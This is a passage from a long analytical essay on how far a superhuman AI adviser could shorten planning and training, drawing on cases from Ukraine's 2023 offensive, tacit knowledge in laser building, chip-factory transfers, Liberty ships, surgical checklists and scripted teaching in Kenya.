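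Poor training explains many of the mistakes in June, such as drivers leaving the cleared lanes. It can't be the whole explanation, because the skilful attack near Rivnopil gained ground no faster than the others. But that attack was a small action by territorial troops, and nobody tried the plan with the force it was written for, so it is unclear what a fully trained armoured brigade could have done.

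### The plan of September and the army of June

Watling and colleagues think the original plan was reasonable and that an attack with the intended force and speed could have reached Tokmak. By June, Ukraine could no longer attack with either. The number of Russian troops in Ukraine had risen from about 200,000 in the autumn to about 420,000, and they had learned from leaks and public statements where to expect the attack. Ukrainian planners went ahead, hoping that a violent first blow would break Russian morale, as they believed it had near Kharkiv in 2022. Watling and colleagues say the Russians collapsed there mainly because they had too few soldiers.

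This hope had some support outside Ukraine. In *Meatgrinder*, published in May 2023, Watling and Reynolds themselves expected Russian units to lose coordination quickly if the Ukrainians could disrupt their defences. Disrupting those defences was the difficult part, and the planners had no good account of how they would do it.

Most of the failure therefore seems to have come from a plan that no longer matched the army or the enemy, though bad execution greatly increased the losses. It isn't possible to put a percentage on either cause, because the plan should have allowed for the poor training that caused the mistakes. A better adviser would very probably have rejected the June version of the plan, and would not have needed special insight to do so. The war games had identified minefields and Russian helicopters as serious dangers, and American intelligence agencies gave the offensive only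 a 50-50 chance of success.

It is less clear what the adviser should have recommended instead. Eight months of training that began in September 2022 would have ended in May 2023, in time for the offensive. If training had begun with the pledges in January, it would have ended in September, and the troops would have faced still deeper defences. The best advice therefore had to come early, and following it required Western governments to decide on equipment months sooner than they did. By June the sensible choices were a smaller attack or none, with the reserves kept for later.

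Ukraine's leaders feared losing foreign support if they had no victory to show, which gave them a reason to attack anyway. An adviser would have had to weigh that danger against the harm a failed offensive would do. It would also have needed to know whether its main task was to take Melitopol or to keep foreign weapons arriving.

### Drones that changed faster than brigades

The same army could change some of its methods quickly. Within a week of the first assaults, small teams were clearing mines by hand at twilight, when they could see the ground but the Russians could not easily see them. When a Russian machine-gun post in a building held up the infantry during the fighting for Robotyne, a drone company in the 47th strapped explosives to two racing drones and flew them through the windows. Such first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset, cost less than $1,000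 each.

Drone crews can learn faster than armoured brigades, partly because the pilot sees at once whether an attack worked. If Russian jamming cuts the signal, a technician can change the radio or the software and try again the next day, without retraining several thousand people. A failed experiment loses one cheap drone. Major American weapons, by contrast, are in development for more than a decade before troops first use them.

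Ukraine has since built this kind of feedback into its purchasing. Units earn points for strikes they can prove on video, and since 2025 they have been able to spend them on drones in an online government marketplace. Money goes to the equipment that pilots find useful, and no central office has to predict which model will work next month. The scheme also gives units a reason to prefer targets that earn many points or are easy to film, even when another target matters more to the battle.

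The enemy also learns. The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite, was about 70 per cent effective early in the war. By August 2023 Russian jamming had cut this to 6 per cent, so gunners needed about 17 shells for each hit instead of one or two. Watling and colleagues describe a similar problem with drones. Ukrainian workshops kept improving them, but by the time a factory could make a new version in large numbers, the Russians often had a countermeasure. Fast local changes are hard to combine with mass production because a factory works best when the design stays the same.

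*Ukraine's War Effort in Mid-2026* (Blauvelt, 2026) reports that by 2025 drones and better surveillance had created "kill zones" along the front, where conventional vehicles were largely ineffective. Russia still made small gains there, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 29, 2026* judged that Ukraine had largely blocked Russian advances. Quick adaptation has thus helped Ukraine defend itself. Drones are easier to use in defense than in attack, because the pilots can stay put near their own antennas. In *Back in the Trenches*, Biddle argues that both sides have adapted so much that the new equipment has changed the results of battles less than one might expect. Neither side has used it to achieve the kind of breakthrough Ukraine planned in 2023.

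### Leaving the method to subordinates

Armies have long planned for friction with mission command, in which the commander states the aim and the reason for it and leaves the method to subordinates. A lieutenant ordered to take the crossroads by noon, so that another unit can use the road, can look for another route if a truck blocks the eastern lane, whereas an order to advance down that lane at five o'clock would be useless. At Novodarivka, one platoon noticed that the Russians had moved and could no longer see a fold in the ground west of the village. The platoon crept along the fold and helped take the crossroads.

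Some decisions can't be left to subordinates. A driver who chooses his own route through a minefield will probably hit a mine, and artillery crews have to know where their own infantry will be. Radio frequencies also need central control, because Ukrainian jammers often interfered with Ukrainian drones. A good plan would specify these few things precisely and let subordinates decide the rest.

Mission command also depends on junior leaders whom commanders trust, and Ukraine had lost many of its best. Watling and Reynolds found that brigade headquarters therefore directed small attacks themselves, watching by drone. The headquarters became overloaded, partly because trained staff officers were scarce too. The largest Ukrainian attacks in the offensive involved only a battalion at a time, although the plan had called for whole brigades.

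A superhuman adviser could help a great deal with this staff work. It could prepare timetables for several battalions overnight, assign radio frequencies, and work out what each unit should do if its lane was blocked. It could also write a short statement of the aim for every platoon, leaving the lieutenant free to decide how to achieve it. But a lieutenant who has never led an attack may not know how to decide, and five weeks of training gives him little chance to learn.

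The AI could instead direct such units live through drone cameras, as the Ukrainian headquarters tried to do, if the enemy didn't jam the connection. But it would then have to choose between watching the soldiers and hiding them with smoke. Only 3 per cent of Ukrainian artillery missions fired smoke, even though it had worked well near Rivnopil, because commanders didn't want to lose sight of the battle.

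## Copying a laser from written instructions, and other skills that take time to learn

People in training learn facts that someone could tell them, and they practise until they can act on those facts reliably. A superhuman adviser could supply the facts very quickly but would have less effect on the practice, so the training time it could save depends on how much of that time goes into each.

Skilled people can't say everything they know. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge to describe what they leave unsaid. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend. Scientists and engineers have the same difficulty explaining their equipment, even though they write detailed papers about it.

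### Seven laboratories and a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure, because in denser gas the electricity tends to jump across in one spark instead of exciting the gas evenly. The Canadians solved this by sending very short pulses of electricity across the laser's axis instead of along it. The device became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

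In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how this skill spread. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he interviewed people at each of them and later at five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser himself.

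Scientists kept some of the missing information secret. Their laboratories competed for grants and prestige, so they often answered a visitor's questions without volunteering anything more. One told Collins that he gave "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

Other details were missing because nobody had thought to mention them. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins described how a builder working only from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse, on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then so long that its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stops the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

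The experts themselves didn't fully understand the laser, and one of them had four contradictory theories of how it worked. One laboratory unintentionally misled others when it passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000 in this case.

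The study doesn't prove that nobody could have built the laser from written instructions. Only a few laboratories took part, and many of the early papers were meant to claim credit for a result, not to help others repeat it. A later article gave scale drawings and even manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first telephoned its authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material because of the call. Collins also warned that he had chosen a new experimental field where tacit knowledge was unusually easy to see.

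### Knowledge that is unwritten and knowledge that can't be written

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but haven't put, or can't put, into words and diagrams. A superhuman adviser could write down much of what people could have written down but didn't. The table lists Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge, with examples that seem to fit them and what an adviser could do about each.

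| Kind of knowledge | Example | What an adviser could do |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | Details missing from papers on the laser | Work them out independently |
| Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't realize that the learner needs to hear it | Where to put the capacitor | Include it in the instructions |
| Ostensive: somebody has to point to it or let the learner feel it | How tight a clamp should feel | Show the movement on video, but not the feel |
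| Unrecognized: the expert does it without knowing that it matters | Choosing a transformer whose inductance happens to suit the laser | Calculate it, or compare working copies with failed ones |
| Uncognized: people can do it but don't know how they do it | Forming sentences in their own language | Set exercises and correct mistakes |

An adviser might improve most on human experts in dealing with unrecognized knowledge. If it understood the physics of the laser better than the inventors did, it could have told builders which measurements mattered and which could be rough. It might still have needed someone to measure the parts, because two transformers that look the same can behave differently.

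Collins applied his categories to a measurement that took much longer to spread than the laser. Physicists in Moscow had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals rang for an unusually long time. They reported a quality factor, a number that rises with the length of the ringing, of up to 400 million. Nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million. To make the measurement, physicists hang a crystal in a loop of thread or wire and watch the vibration die away. The loop can absorb some of the vibration, so a small fault in how the crystal hangs makes the reading too low.

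In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group later spent three weeks testing a crystal the Russian had left, trying 20 arrangements of the loop, and failed again. The Russian then checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had told them. When he returned with another crystal in June 1999, he and the group worked for 90 hours in a week and measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

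An adviser with access to the Moscow notebooks could have caught the mistake about the crystal in minutes. It is less clear how much of the remaining year the adviser could have saved, since the group was learning a delicate manual technique as well as facts. The visits also gave the Glasgow physicists a reason to persist, because watching their colleague work led them to trust him before they had seen a high reading themselves.

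### Copying a whole factory

A company that can't tell which details matter can copy all of them. Intel adopted this approach for its chip factories after years of seeing its yield (the share of chips that work) fall whenever it moved a new process from development to manufacturing. Staff called the dip the "Intel U" after its shape on a graph.

Chris McDonald, a manager who had helped to develop Intel's Copy Exactly method, described it in the company's technology journal (Intel, 1998). Engineers had traditionally installed newer equipment or improved the settings with each move. This became risky as the features on chips shrank and small differences began to matter. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect. When Intel introduced chips with features of 0.8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three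 months, and matching yields took about a year.

From the next generation, at 0.5 microns, engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. They could make an exception only if copying was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming competitive advantage. They then compared the new factory with the original at four levels: gas flows and temperatures, the output of each step, special test patterns, and finished chips. If a result differed, they had to find the cause and could not adjust something else to hide the difference.

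Copying makes faults easier to find because it leaves fewer possible causes. If any combination of changes might be responsible for a fault, engineers who change ten things have 1,024 combinations to consider (2¹⁰), while those who change two have only four. At one of the 0.5-micron factories, a subtle fault appeared in the metal lines on the chips. Engineers had only two differences to investigate, and within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in the settings.

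Two new factories matched the yield of the development line, and later ones usually did so from their first test wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on). McDonald had a stake in the method's success. His graphs can't show how much of the improvement came from copying, because they compare different generations of technology and because other changes, such as more audits and closer cooperation between sites, accompanied the copying.

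The method also met resistance. In a talk transcript published by STVP (2024), an Intel executive recalled that the 21 people at a meeting asked whether they could vote on it, and he told them they could but that he had 22 votes. Many engineers disliked losing the freedom to adjust their own factory. They could still suggest improvements, but every site had to adopt a change at the same time. McDonald himself warned against using the method while a technology was still in development, when people need to experiment.

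Even when an Intel factory was an exact copy of another, its staff still needed to learn in person. Intel sent members of its Irish staff to work in the development plant in Oregon before their own factory began using a new process. Globes' *300 Intel Israel employees to undergo training in US* reports that 300 people were leaving to train in Oregon for several months to a year, as 200 colleagues were returning from two years in Ireland.

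### Tainan and Phoenix

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, faced the same problem when it built a factory near Phoenix, Arizona. According to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022), hundreds of American recruits began arriving in Tainan, Taiwan, in April 2021 for 12 to 18 months of training at a working plant.

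In July 2023 TSMC postponed mass production in Arizona from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman said too few workers had the specialized skill to install the equipment (Shilov 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). The company sent hundreds of experienced people from Taiwan to help. TSMC also had to negotiate with workers over safety and management (Silicon UK, *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*).

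Shorter training for the engineers would probably not have opened the factory sooner, because the first recruits would have finished by about October 2022 and the plant didn't make its first engineering wafers until April 2024. An adviser would have saved more time by noticing early that the project lacked equipment installers. The delay may have been shorter than the announcement suggested, since Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) dates the start of mass production to the last quarter of 2024.

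Fortune (2024) reported that the head of TSMC's American division had put the factory's early production yield about four percentage points above that of comparable plants in Taiwan, according to someone who heard him on a webinar. In January 2026, The Business Times' *TSMC eyes smaller tech gap between US and Taiwan chipmaking fabs* called the yields comparable. The factory was using a process that TSMC had already refined in Taiwan.

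About half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan, according to a Rest of World passage that Gruber (2024) quotes, so these yields don't show that the American recruits had mastered the work in 18 months. TSMC had moved much of the tacit knowledge to Arizona by moving the people who had it. A country that wanted 20 such factories at once could not do this, because there would not be enough experienced people to send.

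TSMC seems to be getting faster. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that TSMC now needs four or five quarters to set up a plant abroad instead of about six, because it has more experience with local suppliers, rules and project management. Strong demand for AI chips also gives the company a reason to hurry. Its second Arizona factory should start mass production in the second half of 2027, a few quarters earlier than planned. But TSMC's chief financial officer said that even with faster transfers, bringing the newest technology abroad would take at least a year.

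### Novices with an AI in the laboratory

Most of the people in these cases were already engineers or scientists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI could help people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time.

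Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. So few people finished that the difference would not have been statistically significant even if ten people with AI had done so against five without.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would complete a task using the internet alone, the central estimate is that 28 would with AI, and the interval runs from 15 to 52. The trial therefore doesn't show that the AI models made no difference, since they may have more than doubled success or done some harm. It does make a gain of fivefold or more very unlikely for similar people, tasks and models. It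 is much weaker evidence about newer models, which are considerably more capable, or about a superhuman adviser.

Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, so some might have finished with more time. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. These ratings are only opinions, but they fit Collins's point that some knowledge is easier to show than to describe.

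### A camera on the workbench

An adviser that could see the work would improve most on a manual in jobs with many ways to go wrong. If a job has 30 steps and a beginner could plausibly make any of five mistakes at each, the manual needs 150 warnings, and the reader has to remember the right one at the right moment. An adviser watching through a camera or headset has to mention only the mistakes the worker is about to make. It would see the capacitor on the bench and tell the builder to move it before he connected anything.

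The participants in the laboratory trial could ask questions and send pictures, but first they had to realize that they needed help. Someone who doesn't know that the length of a wire matters won't photograph it. The Russian physicist in Glasgow gave fuller live guidance. He watched the others work, suggested changes and correctly predicted which changes would make the result worse. He could also handle the apparatus himself, which an advice-only AI can't do. An AI watching through a camera couldn't tell how firmly a clamp grips or whether a part feels loose unless somebody added sensors or the worker told it.

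Headsets can also give people practice instead of live guidance. TSMC's new engineers used them to respond to simulated fires and chemical leaks. The main advantage was that they could practice without waiting for a real emergency. AmCham Taiwan's *Why is TSMC Building a Fab in the American Desert?* (2022) reports that the technology can cut the engineers' orientation from six months to four. The article describes no comparison between groups, so the figure is best read as a claim about what the company could achieve.

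### How much of training is practice

When experienced people learn to use a new device, missing information seems to cause most of the delay. The laser builders already knew how to solder, align mirrors and handle high voltages, and once they had built a simple TEA laser, they could build another in days. The group with the impossible electrodes lost months because of a false impression that one sentence could have corrected. A superhuman adviser might reduce such delays to the time it takes to make and test the parts.

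Beginners need more practice, but the evidence doesn't show exactly how much of TSMC's 12 to 18 months of training went to practice and how much to other learning, because trainees learned facts, routines and manual skills together while getting to know their colleagues. If the claim about headsets is right, better teaching and simulation could shorten the orientation period by a third, but that is a guess about one part of the training at one company.

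How long practice takes depends on how often the learner can try. Suppose a technician needs to clear a certain fault 12 times before she can do it reliably, and her machine develops the fault twice a month. She needs six months. If an adviser explains each mistake so well that eight attempts are enough, she needs four months. If she can also go to whichever of six identical machines has the fault, she gets 12 attempts a month and needs about three weeks. This is one advantage of training people at a working plant like the one they will later run.

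It works less well for a large group. If 100 trainees share the same six machines, each gets about one attempt every eight months, and eight attempts take more than five years. Trainees can learn something by watching each other, and a simulator could provide far more attempts if it behaved enough like the real machine. Otherwise, a leader who needs thousands of workers quickly has to simplify the work so it takes less skill, as American shipyards did in the Second World War.

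## Plans made for ordinary workers, from Liberty ships to surgical checklists

American shipyards had to hire thousands of people who had never built a ship. There was no time for them to master the trade, so the yards changed the ship and how they built it.

### One freighter, 2,699 times

In September 1940, while German submarines were sinking British freighters by the dozen, a small group of British shipbuilders arrived in the United States with plans and the authority to order 60 new ships (Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*). The Americans developed the British design into the Liberty ship, a slow, plain freighter with an old-fashioned steam engine, which left turbines for warships.

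Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships in four years, according to Thompson's 1999 draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* In most yards, steel plates came in on the landward side, workers joined them into large sections in a prefabrication area, and cranes lifted the sections onto the hull. After a launch, the yard usually began the next ship in the same berth within 24 hours.

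Prefabrication also made the work easier to learn. Each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding took about a third of the labour. A crane can turn a section on the ground so that the welder looks down at the joint, which is much easier than welding overhead inside a hull. The yards split up the old trades, so a newcomer could learn one kind of joint and repeat it all day.

The first ships at each yard took more than six months from the start of construction to delivery. By late 1943 a ship took 30 days. Output per hour of labour rose by about 40 per cent a year for three years, so the hours needed for each ship fell by nearly two-thirds (1/1.4³ is 0.36). The building time fell further, to about a sixth, so more people must have been working on each ship at once, roughly twice as many if both figures cover the same period. Dozens of people can work on one ship without crowding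 each other if they build separate sections in different parts of the yard.

Economists long attributed these gains to learning by doing. Thompson (2001) found in wartime records that accounting for the yards' investment in new equipment changed estimates of the learning rate. The yards also achieved part of the gain by building worse ships. In a hypothetical yard, hours per ship fall from 100 to 36, and new cranes alone would have cut them to 60. Learning and other causes then explain the 40 per cent fall from 60 to 36, not the full 64 per cent.

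The Liberty ship programme is good evidence that newcomers can build something large and complicated if the plan suits them. They also needed cranes, steel and a government willing to pay for both. Every yard built its first ships slowly, even with a finished design, though some of the delay came from building the yard itself. At Richmond, California, workers finished some ships before the yard was complete.

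### The same checklist in eight hospitals and in 101

Surgeons can add a simple routine to a complicated job, though they can't simplify the human body as the shipyards simplified the freighter. In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-point surgical safety checklist that takes little time and requires no new skill. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm aloud, for example, the patient's identity and allergies, and that no sponge is missing.

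Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent, even though the teams did not complete every item.

Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist, and the Canadian province of Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to do so. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after 101 of them introduced the checklist. The death rate beforehand was 0.71 per cent, and NEJM Journal Watch reports no significant difference afterwards. The complication rate went from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

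The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one Haynes and colleagues found. Each period included more than 100,000 operations, and a death rate of 0.71 per cent means 710 deaths per 100,000. The same proportional fall as in the eight hospitals would have reduced that to about 380. A fall of a tenth, or about 70 deaths, would have been hard to distinguish from chance, so the checklist may still have prevented some deaths.

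The leading explanation for the disappointing result is that staff ticked the boxes without making the checks. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote the editorial accompanying the study, and The Hospitalist raised this doubt in its headline, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Managers can easily count completed forms, but a form looks the same whether or not anybody counted the sponges, so the hospitals' own reports can't show how often staff skipped the checks.

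Ontario also had less room for improvement, since its death rate was less than half that of the eight hospitals. Three months may be too short for a team to form a new habit. The earlier gains may have come partly from a change in staff attitudes to safety that accompanied the checklist, and a province can't decree such a change. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements at the time may also have contributed to those gains.

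An earlier programme against catheter infections had impressed Ontario's health ministry, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* Infections in that programme fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. But besides a printed checklist, which is the easiest part of such a programme to copy, it gave nurses the power to stop a doctor who skipped a step and regularly showed staff their own unit's infection figures.

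### One contract with two employers

A trial in Kenya tested more directly whether it matters who carries out a plan. In 2009 the government announced that it would pay for teachers on fixed-term contracts, outside the civil service. They cost less than civil-service teachers, and a school could replace one who taught badly. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues divided 192 government primary schools at random into three groups of 64 (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). One group could hire a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, another could hire one on an identical contract through the Ministry of Education, and the third got no extra teacher.

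After 17 months, pupils in the charity's group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those in schools without the extra teacher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. The gain in the ministry's group was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This contrast depends on an adjustment for earlier test scores. The ministry's schools had better scores before the trial, so they would probably have done somewhat better afterwards anyway. Without the adjustment, the effects are 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the ministry, too close to tell apart. Bold and colleagues checked the random assignment and the tests, found no serious fault, and concluded that the imbalance was due to chance. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the result would be more secure if it appeared with or without it.

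The ministry's schools were about as likely as the charity's to find a teacher and to place the teacher in the grade the plan intended. But the ministry's teachers waited three months for their pay on average, compared with two for the charity's, and their schools were less likely to receive a monitoring visit. Scores improved less where pay came later. If the delay was the cause, the extra month explains about a third of the gap.

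In October 2010, long before the trial had produced results, political pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike, and the government agreed to make them permanent civil servants. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but 38 per cent of those under the ministry believed the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 per cent of those under the charity. Teachers who expect a permanent job anyway have less reason to worry about whether a school will renew their contract. The gap in scores was about half as large where the ministry's teachers had no contact with the union or the newly hired teachers, though this contact was not randomly assigned.

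Some versions of the scheme seemed to work even under the ministry. With higher pay, central hiring and training for the school's management committee, scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations, but only four schools had this combination. The national programme left out the training. The version in the trial most like the national programme, also tested in four schools, had the worst results of any version under the ministry.

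### Lessons on a tablet

Bridge International Academies, a private chain with more than 400 schools in Kenya, scripted teachers' work much more closely. One of its founders wanted to standardize everything so that the chain could operate like McDonald's. Teachers read each lesson from a tablet computer, with instructions on what to say and when to clear the blackboard, walk round the class or praise a pupil.

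More than 25,000 applicants entered a lottery for 10,000 two-year scholarships to Bridge schools. In *Can Education be Standardized?*, Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues (2022) compared winners with losers, so keener families choosing Bridge can't explain the results. Two years at Bridge raised scores by 0.81 standard deviations for primary pupils and 1.35 for younger children. These gains equal about 0.9 and 1.5 extra years of schooling and are among the largest in the international research. Bridge pupils also did better on questions that required more than memory, and no worse on a test of creative thinking.

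The lottery measures the effect of Bridge schooling as a whole, so the gains can't be credited to the scripts alone. School heads also followed a script, which had them check twice a day that each teacher was on the right lesson and watch one full lesson. Bridge tested pupils up to seven times a year in each subject and used the results to revise the lessons. Its primary classes averaged 20 pupils per teacher, against 34 in public schools, and its school week was longer.

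It also compares Bridge with schools that had many problems. Gray-Lobe and colleagues cite surveys in which Kenyan teachers were missing from class on 47 per cent of unannounced visits. Some of the gain may have come simply from having a teacher in the room, and the same scripts might add little in a well-run school.

Only 23 per cent of Bridge's primary teachers had a teaching certificate when it hired them. Pupils nevertheless gained about as much from teachers who were inexperienced or knew their subject less well as they did from other teachers, and the gains varied little from school to school. The teachers did not need to follow the scripts exactly. In a survey by two teachers' organizations, 52 per cent said they always did and 33 per cent said they did only from time to time.

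Bridge kept its fees low partly by paying teachers a fifth to a third of what public schools paid, for longer hours. Its pupils were somewhat more likely to report hazards on the playing field. Some of Bridge's investors helped fund the evaluation, although the researchers took no money from the company. Bridge has since closed most of its Kenyan schools, and its parent company now mainly sells its methods to governments. Given the experience with contract teachers, the gains may not survive once governments are the employer.

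### Five rules and their arithmetic

These cases suggest five rules for a plan that ordinary people can carry out. None of the studies tested a rule by itself, and each rule has a drawback.

| Rule | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps for each person | A new shipyard worker learns one kind of weld | More handovers between people |
| Little joint timing | A finished hull section can wait until a crane is free | Space, and steel lying idle |
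| Wide tolerances | Bridge pupils learned more although many teachers strayed from the script | A less refined result |
| Quick feedback | School heads look in on lessons twice a day | Supervisors' time |
| Built-in checks | The surgical team confirms the patient's identity before cutting | Time, and false confidence if nobody really checks |

The product rule that applied to Oakland's clearances also applies to the steps of a job. If each of 100 steps goes right 99 per cent of the time and any error spoils the result, the plan succeeds 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a check after each step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, each step goes right 99.9 per cent of the time and the plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Cutting the plan to ten steps, without checks, would also raise its success rate to 90 per cent.

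The same calculation shows the effect of the Ontario problem. If people make only half of the checks but tick every box, they catch 45 per cent of the errors, and the plan succeeds 58 per cent of the time. If they make one check in ten, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time, hardly better than with no checks. In both cases the paperwork would be identical to that of people who made every check. The figures also assume that whoever checks doesn't share the worker's mistake, so using a second person, or a gauge that the part either fits or doesn't, is safer than asking the worker to look again.

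Checks take time, so a planner has to decide where to put them. If ten of the 100 steps each go wrong 5 per cent of the time and the other 90 only 0.5 per cent, the plan succeeds 38 per cent of the time without checks. Checking only the ten risky steps raises this to 61 per cent, and checking the other 90 as well raises it to 91 per cent. A superhuman adviser could probably pick out the risky steps much better than a human planner, especially if it had records of past mistakes.

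Feedback saves more time the sooner it comes. Suppose a job has 100 steps of an hour each, and a test shows that something is wrong but not where. If the crew tests only at the end, it has to repeat all 100 hours after each failure and needs 273 hours on average to get a good result. Testing after every ten steps cuts the average to 111 hours, because each failure means repeating only ten.

Tolerances can matter even more. If the misalignment between the edges of two steel sections has a standard deviation of 5 mm, a joint that allows 10 mm either way will fit about 95 per cent of the time, but the chance that 100 such joints all fit is only about 1 per cent. Allowing 15 mm raises that chance to 76 per cent without requiring different workers or more care.

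### Work that resists a script

In *Solutions When the Solution Is the Problem* (2004), Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock sorted public services by how much judgement each case requires and how many interactions with people the service involves. Setting an interest rate takes a lot of judgement, but a few experts can do it. Vaccination involves many people, but each nurse can follow the same routine. The hardest services, such as classroom teaching and treating the sick, require thousands of people to make daily judgements that nobody at headquarters can see or easily verify.

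Bridge's results suggest that more of teaching can follow a script than this classification implies. The chain helped the weakest pupils most, even though its lessons were uniform. A script can set the order of topics, the examples and the time for practice, but a teacher still has to work out why one child can't subtract. Bridge's results show that doing the scripted parts reliably can help pupils a lot where ordinary schools often fail to do them.

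The more local facts a task depends on, the harder it is to write complete instructions in advance. If the right action depends on three yes-or-no facts, there are eight cases, and a card can list them all. With 15 such facts, there are 32,768 cases. Instructions given during the work could extend scripts to much work that now depends on judgement, provided the worker noticed the 15 facts and reported them correctly.

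Writing good scripts is also expensive, so Bridge needed hundreds of schools to spread the cost. A superhuman adviser could write scripts for a single clinic or a workshop with six employees, and revise them every week.

### What a simple plan gives up

The Liberty ship could be simple because Britain and America needed cargo space more than they needed good ships. Its top speed was about 11 knots. Ignoring time in port, delivering the same cargo takes 36 per cent more ships at 11 knots than at 15. The simpler, slower design therefore increases the cargo delivered only if it lets the yards build over 36 per cent more ships.

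Some goals can't be reached with a simple plan. The Ukrainian brigades could not pause between clearing a lane through the mines and attacking, and a spy plane that must fly at three times the speed of sound can't have wide tolerances everywhere. An adviser can then look for an easier goal that serves the leader nearly as well, but it should say what the leader would give up.

Even a good script won't fit every case. If a service handles 10,000 cases a day and the script fits 95 per cent of them, the other 500 need an expert. If each takes an hour, the service needs 63 experts working eight hours a day. A script that fits 99 per cent of cases reduces that number to 13. But a novice has to recognize an exception before an expert can handle it, and someone who has learned only the script may apply it to a case it doesn't fit.

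An AI could take the place of many of these experts when a worker only needs to be told what to do. When workers can't wait for instructions, the usual answer is mission command, which leaves the method to subordinates and requires them to have training and experience. People usually get that experience by handling ordinary cases for years. If novices with scripts take over all the ordinary cases, the hospital or shipyard needs another way to train the people it will call when a patient bleeds unexpectedly or a hull begins to crack.

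## Software that directs workers in warehouses, cars and call centres

Unlike a teacher's script, which is the same for every class, software can choose each instruction as the work goes on, based on where a worker is and what he has just done. This is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Such step-by-step instruction is the closest thing to live direction that exists on a large scale, though much of the software is far simpler than a modern AI model.

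*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) divides employers' use of such software into three functions. Employers direct workers by recommending some actions and restricting others, evaluate them by recording what they do and collecting ratings, and discipline them by rewarding some and replacing others. Foremen and assembly lines did much of this long before computers, but software can respond to far more detail during the task. At Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer messages from people in distress, software learned from past conversations that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to signal a need for emergency help. The charity cut the wait for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39 by moving such messages to the front of the queue.

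The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about these tools for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The table gives the share of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each kind, from the summary *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

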